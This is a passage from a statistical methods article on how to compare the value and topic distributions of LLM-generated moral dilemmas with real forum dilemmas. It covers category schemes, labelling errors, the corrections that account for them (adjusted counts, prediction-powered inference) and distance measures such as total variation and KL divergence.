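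Chen and colleagues note that their four top groups correspond closely to Schwartz's four. This is encouraging because the two sets of groups came from very different methods. But GPT-4o named the groups, and its training data almost certainly included Schwartz's theory, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if people unfamiliar with the theory had chosen the names.

### Categories that fit only one of the sets

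A list of categories derived from only one of the two sets will fit that set better. Generated sets often come with their own categories. To test whether models can predict their own choices, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) generated 750 dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* by varying the moral conflict, the relationship, the setting and the source of ambiguity. DailyDilemmas comes with 301 values that a language model named. Reusing such lists saves work, but they have no category for anything the generator never writes.

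A list derived from real posts has the opposite problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that none of their topics covers the medical dilemmas familiar from television dramas, probably because such dilemmas are rare in daily life. If a generator wrote many stories about doctors choosing between patients, a labeller would have to put them under topics such as work, family or death. The comparison would then show too many dilemmas about work or death, without showing that the excess came from hospital dramas.

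In an invented example, 12% of real dilemmas are about privacy, 20% are about honesty and 68% are about other values. In the generated set, none are about privacy, 32% are about honesty and 68% are about other values. The researcher based the list of categories on the generated set, so the list has no privacy category. The measured distance therefore depends on how the labeller handles the real privacy dilemmas.

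| Treatment of the privacy dilemmas | Real set | Generated set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give them their own category | 12% privacy, 20% honesty, 68% rest | 0% privacy, 32% honesty, 68% rest | 0.12 |
| Count them as honesty | 32% honesty, 68% rest | 32% honesty, 68% rest | 0 |
| Drop them | 23% honesty, 77% rest | 32% honesty, 68% rest | 0.09 |
| Label them "none of these" | 12% none, 20% honesty, 68% rest | 0% none, 32% honesty, 68% rest | 0.12 |

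Forcing dilemmas that fit no category into the nearest one makes the measured gap disappear, and dropping them shrinks it. Labeling them "none of these" recovers the full gap, even though the list still lacks the right category. If 12% of one set and 0% of the other get this label, a researcher can read those dilemmas to find out what is missing.

The "none of these" label works less well when many dilemmas in both sets fit no other category. If 10% of each set gets this label, it adds nothing to the distance, even if the real dilemmas with the label all concern privacy and the generated ones all concern hospitals. Splitting this category could add at most the smaller of the two shares to the distance, in this case 0.10. Researchers should therefore report the "none of these" share for each set.

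The share of "other" or "none of the above" answers depends on how the labelling works. When Nguyen and colleagues asked people to choose among the four topics that their model ranked highest for a new post, 5.4% of answers were "none of the above". The figure rose to 9.5% when they replaced two of the four topics with random ones. A low share also proves little when the posts come from the same source as the categories. In the study by Yudkin and colleagues, the students almost never chose "other", but they were labelling posts from the forum that had supplied the categories.

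*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* has a useful label, "thin morality", for comments that express a moral concern without clearly referring to any of the six foundations. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) treats these comments as having no foundation, which groups them with comments that aren't about morality. That makes sense for training a classifier, but in a comparison of two sets of dilemmas it would hide how much moral content the scheme fails to cover.

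Researchers can avoid missing many categories by drawing up the list from both real and generated dilemmas. They should read equal numbers of each, since the larger sample would otherwise dominate the categories, and then leave those dilemmas out of the comparison. Russo and colleagues similarly pooled explanations from people and models before clustering them. A rare kind of dilemma may still not turn up in the sample, which would leave it without a category.

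The researchers should freeze the list before labelling begins, so that they can't add or merge categories once they see how this changes the result. If the "none of these" dilemmas later reveal an important missing category, the researchers can add it in a second version, relabel every dilemma in both sets and report both results.

They also need to keep the definitions fixed, because the same name can cover different things. Schwartz's "security" includes the stability of society. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI advisers, defined it for its labelling models as safety, stability and order for oneself and one's family. A dilemma about reporting a stranger's suspicious behaviour to the police might count as security under the first definition but not the second.

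### Why merging categories never increases the distance

Forcing privacy dilemmas into the honesty category is one example of a general rule: merging categories can lower the total variation distance or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose two categories have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the real set and $q_1$ and $q_2$ in the generated set. Then

$$|(p_1+p_2)-(q_1+q_2)| \le |p_1-q_1| + |p_2-q_2|$$

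The left side is what the merged category adds to the sum of differences, and the right side is what the two separate categories add. If the real set has more of one category and less of the other than the generated set, the surplus cancels some or all of the shortage when the categories are merged. If both differences have the same sign, nothing cancels and the two sides are equal.

Merging categories can make the generated set look much more realistic without any change to the dilemmas. In the running example, the generated set's share of family dilemmas is 20 points too low and its share of work dilemmas is 28 points too high. Merging these two domains gives 52% in the real set and 60% in the generated one, a difference of only 8 points. Adding the differences for romance (15 points), friends (0) and strangers (7) brings the total to 30, so the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

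Merging family, romance and friends, by contrast, leaves the distance at 0.35. The generated set has too few dilemmas about family and romance and the right number about friends, so there is no surplus among them to cancel the shortage. The merged category makes up 80% of the real set and 45% of the generated one, a shortage of 35 points. The generated set still has surpluses of 28 points for work and 7 for strangers.

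Figures from Russo and colleagues show how much of a gap can remain after categories are merged. Nine values, including autonomy, care and respect, appear in the top ten for both people and models. They make up 78.4% of the values that models mentioned in their explanations and 33.1% of those that people mentioned. Merging the nine into one category and all the other values into another would give a distance of 0.45, so the distance over all 60 values must be at least that large. But merging values by meaning could make the gap look smaller. For example, if "care" included "nurturing" and "sensitivity", and people mentioned those two more often than models did, their mentions would offset some of the models' extra mentions of care.

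A large distance under a coarse scheme is strong evidence of a gap, because any finer version of the same scheme will show at least as large a distance. This assumes that the researcher forms the broader categories by merging existing labels, since labelling the dilemmas again from scratch can introduce new errors that increase the distance. A small distance under a coarse scheme may only mean that differences within the broad categories have cancelled out. Developers who want their generated set to look realistic therefore have an incentive to choose broad categories, which is another reason to fix the categories in advance.

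### How fine the categories should be

The rule might seem to favour the finest list available, but fine categories leave few dilemmas in each. The problem is worst for conflicts, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of values. For the hierarchy of Chen and colleagues, the average number of posts per pair could be at most:

| Level of the hierarchy | Values | Pairs of different values | Posts per pair |
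|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 6 | 955 |
| Third | 33 | 528 | 11 |
| Second | 175 | 15,225 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 2,288 | 2,616,328 | 0.002 |

Even a very large collection has few examples of many topic pairs. Among over 100,000 posts, Nguyen and colleagues found at least 50 for only 396 of the 1,081 possible pairs, and none for 33.

When categories are small, chance creates differences that don't exist in the sources. If a category's true share is 1% in both sources, a set of 1,000 dilemmas from each will have about ten in that category, but one set could easily have seven and the other thirteen. Each difference is tiny, but hundreds of them add up to a substantial distance between the sets. Two samples from the same source can therefore look different under a scheme with many small categories, but categories that are too broad can hide real differences between sources.

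With a hierarchy of categories, researchers do not have to choose a single level of detail. They label each dilemma once, using the finest categories that labellers can reliably tell apart, then merge these into broader ones and report the distance between the generated and real sets at each level. If the distance hardly falls as the categories get broader, the generated set has too much or too little of whole areas of life or broad groups of values. If it falls sharply, that suggests differences within the broad groups, or chance, and researchers need to find out which.

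Merging can also help when two collections use different lists. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* merges equality and proportionality back into fairness because its two other data sources don't separate them. But merging also makes some conflicts disappear. Siblings who disagree about whether to split an inheritance equally or give more to the one who cared for their parents are weighing equality against proportionality. After the merge, both sides of their dilemma are labeled as fairness.

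All levels of a hierarchy share its assumptions, so researchers should also use at least one unrelated scheme. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of value dilemmas for testing language models, also has a four-level hierarchy, but its top groups are survival security, social order and civilizational progress. It puts teamwork under civilizational progress, whereas Chen and colleagues' hierarchy might well put it under connection. Merging the categories of one scheme doesn't produce the other, so generated and real dilemmas can be close under one and far apart under the other. If the generated set lacks dilemmas about close relationships under both schemes, the finding probably doesn't depend on how either team drew its categories.

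### One value, several values or an opposed pair

A dilemma involves at least two considerations, so the scheme needs a rule for assigning its value label. The simplest rule is to record one main value. This suits the distance formula, but it leaves out the conflict, and the choice of main value is often close to arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem with topics. For new posts, people picked the model's top topic in 59.2% of their answers and at least one of its top two in 81.9%. The model often rated its top two topics almost equally, so the researchers described each post by an unordered pair of topics.

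Another option is to record every value that applies, as Yudkin and colleagues did with their dilemma types. This loses less information. Researchers can still use the distance formula if they divide each dilemma equally among its values, so that a dilemma with three values adds a third to each. But the resulting totals don't show which values appeared together, or whether they supported the same action or opposite ones.

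An opposed pair records one value for each action, which fits the definition of a dilemma best. Chen and colleagues used this method, although they acknowledge that an option often reflects several values. Schwartz's ten values give 45 pairs of different values and ten more that pair a value with itself. Those ten are worth keeping because the same value can support both actions, as benevolence does when someone can visit either a sick parent or a sick child, but not both.

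Merging values into broader groups creates more of these same-value pairs. At the level of 33 values, security against stability was the fourth most frequent conflict in the women's forum. At the top level, both belong to "security and stability". Chen and colleagues' winning rate leaves out conflicts within a single group, so this common kind of dilemma has no effect on the models' final scores.

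Two values should count as opposed if the dilemma sets them against each other, even if a theory of values treats them as compatible. Zhang and colleagues took all 12 of their conflicts from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, such as power against universalism. Park and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 200 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas by having two language models label the value behind each side. Opposite values appeared in 57 of the dilemmas under one model's labels and in 49 under the other's. Most of the rest set a value, such as benevolence, against one that the theory treats as compatible, for example care for one person against a family's stability.

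DailyDilemmas is a generated set, so these figures can't show how often real dilemmas involve opposite values. But the advice forums suggest that a scheme limited to theoretical opposites would cover many career dilemmas and leave many relationship dilemmas labelled "none of these". Stability against growth, the leading conflict in the careers forum, is between opposites on Schwartz's circle. Security against commitment, which ranks among the top five in the other three forums, is between two neighbours, conservation and self-transcendence.

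Labellers can avoid most of these losses by recording every value that supports each action and marking one main value for each. Researchers can then calculate the distance from the two main values and use the full record to check whether the result depends on which values the labellers marked as main.

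## Labelling both sets and allowing for errors

Once the categories are fixed, a researcher has to apply them to thousands of dilemmas, usually by having a language model label most of them. The model will get some labels wrong. If it makes the same mistakes on generated and real dilemmas, the gap between the two sets will look smaller than it is. If it makes different mistakes on each set, the measured gap can be too large, too small, or even in the wrong direction.

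The procedure has four steps.

1. Put both sets into a common form, or test how much the form affects the labels.
2. Hide where each dilemma came from, and shuffle the two sets together.
3. Label every dilemma with the same classifier, or with the same model and prompt.
4. Have people label a random sample from each set.

### Form, source and labeller

A forum post may spend three paragraphs on a wedding guest list before it gets to the conflict, while a generated dilemma would state the conflict in two sentences. A labeller could easily miss a value in the post and find it in the generated version. One way to prevent this is to have a model rewrite both sets in the same style. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model alter forum posts for their experiment, two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check, including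 those for coherence and unintended changes.

Rewriting a dilemma can change its labels even if the core conflict stays the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models' edits altered the meaning of people's writing and made it more emotional and argumentative. If a rewrite makes a quarrel over a restaurant bill sound heartfelt, a labeller might put it under care instead of fairness.

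Researchers can also leave the real posts alone and make the generated dilemmas messier. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote scenarios as casual first-person messages like those people type to ChatGPT. Human checkers then judged, among other things, whether a person might believably write each message. Across 202 messages, their agreement on this was decent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they still disagreed about some messages.

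Testing the rewrite on a small sample is safer than rewriting everything. The researcher takes perhaps 200 dilemmas from each set, labels the original and rewritten versions with the same prompt, and compares the share of dilemmas given each label. If the shares barely change, the researcher can use the originals. If the gap between the sets narrows after the rewrite, either the form of the originals was misleading the labeller or the rewrite removed some of the content. Labelling the original texts by hand can show which.

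Hiding a text's source matters more for human labellers than for models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge comments that contained logical fallacies. Participants fell for the fallacies more often when a note said that a person had written the comment, with or without AI help. The judgments of three language models varied less with the note. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), telling models that a person or a language model had written a text shifted their agreement scores by less than 1%.

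Deleting the source label doesn't fully hide a dilemma's source, since forum abbreviations give away a real post and polished prose suggests a generated one. Researchers can remove the abbreviations and, after the labelling, ask the labellers to guess whether a few of the dilemmas were real or generated. If the labellers nearly always guess correctly, the researchers should report that the labelling wasn't really blind.

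The labelling model should also differ from the model that wrote the dilemmas. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write translation tests and grade the answers, and each model ranked itself first. Labelling values is a different task, but a model could plausibly find the intended value more easily in a story it wrote than in a post someone else wrote. For a similar reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't let the model that had altered the posts judge them.

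### Why a generator's own tags are not labels

Many generated sets, including DailyDilemmas, come with value tags from the model that wrote them. Reusing these tags would save half the labelling, but they describe either the plan for each dilemma or the generator's own classification of the result. Real posts have no such tags, so the researcher would be comparing the generator's tags on one set with a different model's labels on the other.

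Suppose a generator writes 1,000 dilemmas and tags 200 of them "honesty". A reader who hasn't seen the tags labels 50 of those "loyalty" instead, because they are mostly about keeping a friend's trust, and labels none of the other 800 "honesty". The share of honesty dilemmas is then 20% by the tags and 15% by the reader's labels. If the same reader also labels 15% of the real dilemmas "honesty", comparing the generator's tags with the reader's labels for the real set would show a 5-point gap, even though the reader found the same share in both sets.

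Researchers often check labels by asking people whether they accept them, the same lenient test that Chen and colleagues used for their hierarchy. For *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 people judged a model's value labels on 120 dilemmas and accepted 80.3% of the labels from Moral Foundations Theory and 83.5% of those from Schwartz's theory. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), two reviewers each accepted the labels on about 86% of sentences from models' answers to medical dilemmas. These reviewers didn't look for missing labels, and nobody tested whether errors were equally common on both sides of a dilemma.

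Park and colleagues used a stricter check. Their annotators didn't know the intended labels and had to work out which option someone who prioritized a given value would choose, and which value each piece of advice emphasized. The annotators mostly recovered the intended values, but they saw only 11 dilemmas, all of which had passed several earlier filters. The result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of tags that a model attaches to thousands of stories without screening.

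### How hard the labels are

Even with a clear list of ten values, models make many mistakes, some of them mainly in one direction. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models, or versions of them, 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models had to name the value that each text expressed most clearly, then their second and third choices. One model often failed to give a usable answer, so the main results come from the other 20.

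The model's first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among its top three 89.2% of the time. About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as random errors would produce. Confusing two neighbouring values would do little harm if the errors were equally common in both directions, but several of the most common confusions occurred more often in one direction than the other.

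| Correct value | Value the models chose instead | How often | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The typical error was to label a text about fairness to everyone as one about kindness to someone. As a result, universalism received only 5.8% of the labels and tradition 6.7%, though each was the correct label for 10% of the texts. These two shortages alone mean that the total variation distance between the labelled and true shares is at least 0.075.

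The direction and size of the errors also depend on the model. One version of Qwen labelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. SOLAR labelled hedonism as stimulation 71% of the time, while Granite labelled stimulation as hedonism 66% of the time. A researcher who used SOLAR to label the real set and Granite to label the generated set could find a large difference even if the two sets were identical.

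Dilemmas from forums are probably harder to label than these texts. Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts to which two other models had given the same label, and those models agreed on just a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled. The instructions named the values but left out definitions, which a careful researcher would add. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 85.9% of the time, and it is fairly small, so larger models may do better. But two people labelling each text independently chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

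People agree even less when a text can express several values to different degrees. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. Every rater had completed a short training and passed a test. Across 5,211 posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201. The average between a person and GPT-4o was 0.165, and it rose to 0.294 after the researchers trained GPT-4o on 600 posts where people had largely agreed.

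Epstein and colleagues stress that this measure understates agreement. If one rater sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that 17 values are absent, but their correlation is −0.05. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the measure excludes the post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) applied a more forgiving measure to 4,503 of the same posts and found that a model was typically 1.45 points from the raters' consensus, closer than an individual rater, at 1.74.

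Labels can still be useful for comparing sets when agreement is low, because a share is an average over many dilemmas. But low agreement does affect who should do the hand labelling. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, agreement with the group's average was clearest when the group had more than three or four raters, so a researcher should have at least three people label each dilemma and combine their answers. For 8 of the 19 values, how much raters cared about a value also predicted whether they saw it in a post. The same people should therefore label both the real and the generated dilemmas, in mixed order, because with separate panels the gap would partly reflect differences between the panels.

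### Equal errors shrink a gap

A labeller who is equally unreliable on both sets will usually make them look more alike. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain this with an example about party manifestos and news articles. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and a classifier detects half of the sentences that express it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't.

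In manifestos, the classifier correctly flags 7% of sentences and wrongly flags another 4.3%, for a total of 11.3%. In news, it correctly flags 3% and wrongly flags another 4.7%, for a total of 7.7%. The measured difference is 3.6 points, although the true difference is 8. This shrinkage, called attenuation, occurs because misses remove more from the group where the value is common and false alarms add more to the group where it is rare.

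In symbols, let $p$ be the true share, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The measured share $m$ is on average

$$m = d\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For a real set $R$ and a generated set $G$ with the same $d$ and $f$, subtracting one measured share from the other gives

$$m_R - m_G = (d - f)(p_R - p_G)$$

In the example, $d - f$ is 0.45, and 0.45 × 8 is 3.6 points. Statisticians call $d - f$ Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the text.

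The two measured shares average 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%. A researcher who checks only how often the classifier finds the value overall would therefore think it was working well, even though the measured difference between the two sets is less than half the true difference.

The same thing happens with several categories. If the labeller confuses categories at the same rates in both sets, the total variation distance between the labelled shares can't exceed the distance between the true ones, apart from sampling noise. Let $M_{ab}$ be the chance that a dilemma of true category $b$ gets label $a$. Then

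$$\tfrac12\sum_a \Big|\sum_b M_{ab}(p_b - q_b)\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_b |p_b - q_b| \sum_a M_{ab} \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_b |p_b - q_b|$$

The last step works because every dilemma gets exactly one label, so for each true category the chances of receiving the different labels add up to 1. Merging two categories is the extreme case, where the labeller always labels one as the other. Like broad categories, equal errors help a developer who wants a generated set to look realistic. If the measured gap is large despite these errors, the true gap is at least as large.

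### Unequal errors can create a gap or hide one

The previous calculation assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets, but there are good reasons to expect them to differ. A generated dilemma tends to state its conflict directly, while a real post may obscure it. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The questions were often valid, but they were easier for models than the ones people had written.

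In a hypothetical example, honesty is at stake in 20% of the dilemmas in each set. The labeller detects 90% of these in the tidy generated text, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. In the real posts, it detects 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | True share | Found correctly | False alarms | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated set | 20% | 18.0% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| Real set | 20% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |

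The researcher would report that the generator overuses honesty by 5.6 points, and a bigger sample would only make this false result look more certain. The same error rates could also hide a true difference. If honesty were at stake in 32.4% of the real posts, the labeller would report 19.6% for both sets and miss a gap of more than 12 points.

With different error rates, the measured gap becomes

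$$m_R - m_G = (J_R\,p_R - J_G\,p_G) + (f_R - f_G)$$

The true gap no longer appears as a separate term in the formula, so the researcher can't recover its size or even its direction without knowing the error rates in each set. Labelling errors can also hide missing cells, because a single false positive can make an empty cell look filled.

Yeste and Rosso measured unequal error rates in real manifestos and news. For concern about equality and justice, one of Schwartz's 19 values, their classifier detected 55% of the manifesto sentences that expressed it but 41% of the news sentences that did. Its false alarm rate was also higher in manifestos, at 8.1% compared with 2.8% in news. Both differences make the value look more common in manifestos than it would if the error rates were equal.

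### Three ways to correct the shares

If people label a sample that the classifier has also labelled, a researcher can estimate the errors and correct for them. The oldest correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In text analysis it is also known as the adjusted count. It solves the formula for the measured share to get the true one:

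$$\hat p = \frac{m - f}{d - f}$$

In the manifesto example, (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 gives back 14%, and (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 gives back 6%.

For a list of categories, the researcher needs a confusion matrix, a table that gives the chance of each label for each true category. If $\mathbf m$ is the list of measured shares and $\mathbf p$ the list of true ones, then

$$\mathbf m = M\,\mathbf p \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \hat{\mathbf p} = M^{-1}\,\mathbf m$$

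Suppose a set contains only universalism and benevolence dilemmas, in equal numbers, and a labeller confuses the two at the rates Chetvergov and colleagues found. The labeller marks 70.5% of the universalism dilemmas and 2.9% of the benevolence dilemmas as universalism, so the measured share of universalism is 36.7%. With two categories, the matrix calculation is the same as the adjusted count, and (36.7 − 2.9) / (70.5 − 2.9) × 100 recovers the true share of 50%.

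The matrix quickly becomes hard to estimate as the number of values grows. Ten values allow 90 possible confusions, and eight dilemmas about tradition are too few to estimate reliably how often the labeller mistakes tradition for security. The corrected shares can also be negative, which happens if a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 5% finds a value in only 3% of a set.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating error rates. It starts with the classifier's share in the whole set, then adds the difference between the people's share and the classifier's share in the hand-labelled sample:

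$$\hat p = m_{\text{all}} + (h_{\text{sample}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose the classifier finds honesty in 14.0% of all the real posts. In a random sample of 400, people find it in 88 (22.0%) and the classifier in 62 (15.5%). The correction is the 6.5-point difference, which raises the estimate for the whole set from 14.0% to 20.5%. This is lower than the 22.0% from the hand labels alone because the classifier found honesty more often in the sample than in the whole set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many such posts.

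When the classifier is poor, it is better to rely on it less. A refinement called PPI++ does this with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 gives the hand-labelled share alone. The researcher picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

| Correction | What the researcher needs | What has to be true |
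|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count | Detection and false-alarm rates for each value | The rates in the hand-labelled sample are the rates in the set |
| Confusion matrix | The rate of every possible confusion | The same, for every pair of categories |
| Prediction-powered inference | Hand labels and classifier labels on one sample | The sample is representative of the set |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour the adjusted count because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it still works when a value is more common in the hand-labelled sample than in the set, as long as the labeller's error rates stay the same. In a comparison of generated and real dilemmas, the error rates may not stay the same, but the researcher can easily draw a random sample from each set. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice, provided that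 each set gets its own sample and correction.

All of these corrections add uncertainty, because they estimate the error rates from a hand-labelled sample. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the adjusted count to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements. It repeatedly resampled both the models' answers and the hand-labelled examples, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. For EuroLLM, the corrected rate was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 33.0% to 100%. An interval that ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would have been much too narrow.

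### One correction for both sets can make things worse

To save work, a researcher might estimate a single pair of error rates from a mixed sample and use it to correct both sets. In the invented honesty case, an even mixture of the two sets would have an average detection rate of 70% and an average false-alarm rate of 3.5%. With these rates, the adjusted count raises the generated set's figure from 19.6% to 24.2% and the real set's from 14.0% to 15.8%. The true gap is zero, but the correction widens the measured gap from 5.6 points to 8.4 because it compensates for a shrinkage that did not occur.

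*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be with real data. Two models answered biology questions from a standard test, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was right. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A shared adjusted count put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*J* = 0.09) and did somewhat better for Qwen (*J* = 0.38). PPI++ with a separate correction for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true gap.

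Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group, and the difference between them with its confidence interval. For labelled dilemmas, a clear difference would rule out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the difference isn't statistically significant. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

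### How the corrections performed on value labels

Yeste and Rosso ran the most relevant test, because it examined how well methods compare values between groups of texts. Experts had labelled sentences from news articles and manifestos in nine languages with Schwartz's 19 values. The researchers trained a classifier on some of the documents, used others to set up the corrections, and kept 14,569 sentences for testing. They then checked how well each method reproduced the differences in the experts' labels between manifestos and news, and between languages.

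The table shows how much each method changed the size of the differences between manifestos and news, where 1 means no change. It also gives the percentage of the 126 clear differences between languages that each method found.

| Method | Size of manifesto–news differences | Clear language differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 0.96 | 49% |
| Averages of the classifier's calibrated probabilities | 0.66 | 58% |
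| Adjusted counts, same error rates for all groups | 2.6 to 3.9 | 37% to 46% |
| Adjusted counts, separate error rates for each group | 0.97 | 10% |
| Hand labels alone | not measured | 74% |
| Prediction-powered inference for each group | not measured | 86% |

Adjusting the counts inflated the differences up to 3.9-fold. For concern about equality and justice, one version of the adjustment raised the manifestos' lead from 10.2 points to 30.4. The plain counts had been about right here because extra false alarms in the manifestos happened to offset the shrinkage that labelling errors cause. The adjustment reversed the shrinkage but left the false alarms in. Estimating error rates separately for each group corrected the average size of the differences, but the estimates were so imprecise that the method found almost none of the clear language differences.

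The plain counts in the table use thresholds that make the classifier assign each value as often as the experts did in a separate sample. With the default threshold, the same classifier assigned 39% too few values, and with the threshold that scored best on the standard accuracy measure, it assigned 28% too many.

Language models did worse than the classifier. Gemma-2-9B, given a few labelled examples, assigned 61% to 86% too many values, depending on the setup. Experts found the value of excitement and novelty more often in manifestos than in news, by 4.8 points, but one version of the model assigned it more often to news, by 3.2 points. Gemma-2-9B is small and well behind the models of late 2026, so these figures probably overstate the errors a researcher would face now. The reversal is still a good reason to check a newer model against hand labels before using its counts.

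The success of prediction-powered inference also calls for some caution, because a different team labelled each language and the teams had different habits. About 30% of the French and English sentences received a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. A correction based on each team's labels reflects those habits along with any real differences in the texts. If one panel labels both sets of dilemmas, this problem mostly disappears, and the gain over plain counts might be smaller.

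### How much to label by hand

Yeste and Rosso found that about 20 annotated documents per group were enough for the separate correction to beat plain counts on the clearest differences. But 20 dilemmas may not be enough, because a dilemma with one main value per action provides far less information than one of their long documents. The 22 or so documents per language contained over 600 labelled sentences on average.

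Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 hand labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected share in that example is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. When they tested the method on real comparisons between chatbots, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

The invented honesty case gives a more useful idea of the numbers. Suppose both sets are very large and people label 400 dilemmas from each. With a true share of 20%, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

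| | Hand labels alone | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated set | ±3.9 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.8 points |
| Real set | ±3.9 points | ±3.6 points | ±3.4 points |

The classifier helps a lot on the generated text, where it is accurate, and very little on the real posts. With prediction-powered inference, the margin of error for the gap between the sets is about 4.1 points. That is enough to show that the generator uses a value 10 points too often, but not to settle a difference of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,700 hand labels in each set. It makes sense to label more of the real dilemmas, since the classifier's errors are worse there, but splitting the original 800 labels two to one in favor of the real set would only narrow the margin from 4.1 to 3.9 points.

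The samples have to be random within each set. If a researcher chooses dilemmas that look interesting, or equal numbers from each category, the simple formula for prediction-powered inference gives the wrong correction. Researchers can sample extra dilemmas from a rare category if they record each dilemma's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

If a value appears in 2% of dilemmas, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight examples, which is too few to learn much about the classifier's errors on that value. Most of the 55 possible pairs of Schwartz's ten values are also too rare. A researcher can correct the shares of the common values and of the four broad groups, but should treat the uncorrected figures for rare pairs as leads to follow up by reading the dilemmas.

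There is also a case for using only the hand labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks and found that 100 hand labels were better than 100,000 model labels at preventing false findings. Combining the two with statistical corrections didn't generally prevent false findings better than hand labels alone. But in Yeste and Rosso's test, the combination found more of the real differences than hand labels did. The two results are compatible, because a method can find more real differences and also produce more false findings.

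A reasonable plan for comparing dilemmas is to have at least three people label about 400 from each set, then calculate the gap twice, once from the hand labels alone and once with a separate error correction for each set. If the two results differ on which set has more of a given value, the researcher should label more dilemmas before claiming a gap in either direction.

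## Measuring the distance between two sets of labels

Once both sets have labels, a researcher can calculate how far apart their category shares are. Total variation distance treats a gap of 10 percentage points the same whether a category makes up 1% of one set and 11% of the other, or 45% and 55%. Measures from information theory give the first gap more weight, because the category is eleven times as common in one set as in the other.

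### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The best known of these measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a real set with shares $p_i$ and a generated set with shares $q_i$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is measured in bits, and in the invented example with five domains it is 0.45 bits. If someone reads domain labels drawn from the real set without knowing which set they come from, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the real set by $2^{0.45}$, or about 1.37, on average. Ten labels would typically turn even odds into about 22 to 1.

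The order of the sets matters. Starting from the generated set gives 0.50 bits instead of 0.45, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

A worse problem arises when the generated set has no examples of a category. If 12% of real dilemmas concern privacy and none of the generated ones do, the formula divides 0.12 by zero and the divergence is infinite. An infinite value makes some sense, since a single privacy label would prove that the dilemmas came from the real set. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, call such a category a "magic word". They compared the words spoken in London criminal trials that ended in guilty and not-guilty verdicts.

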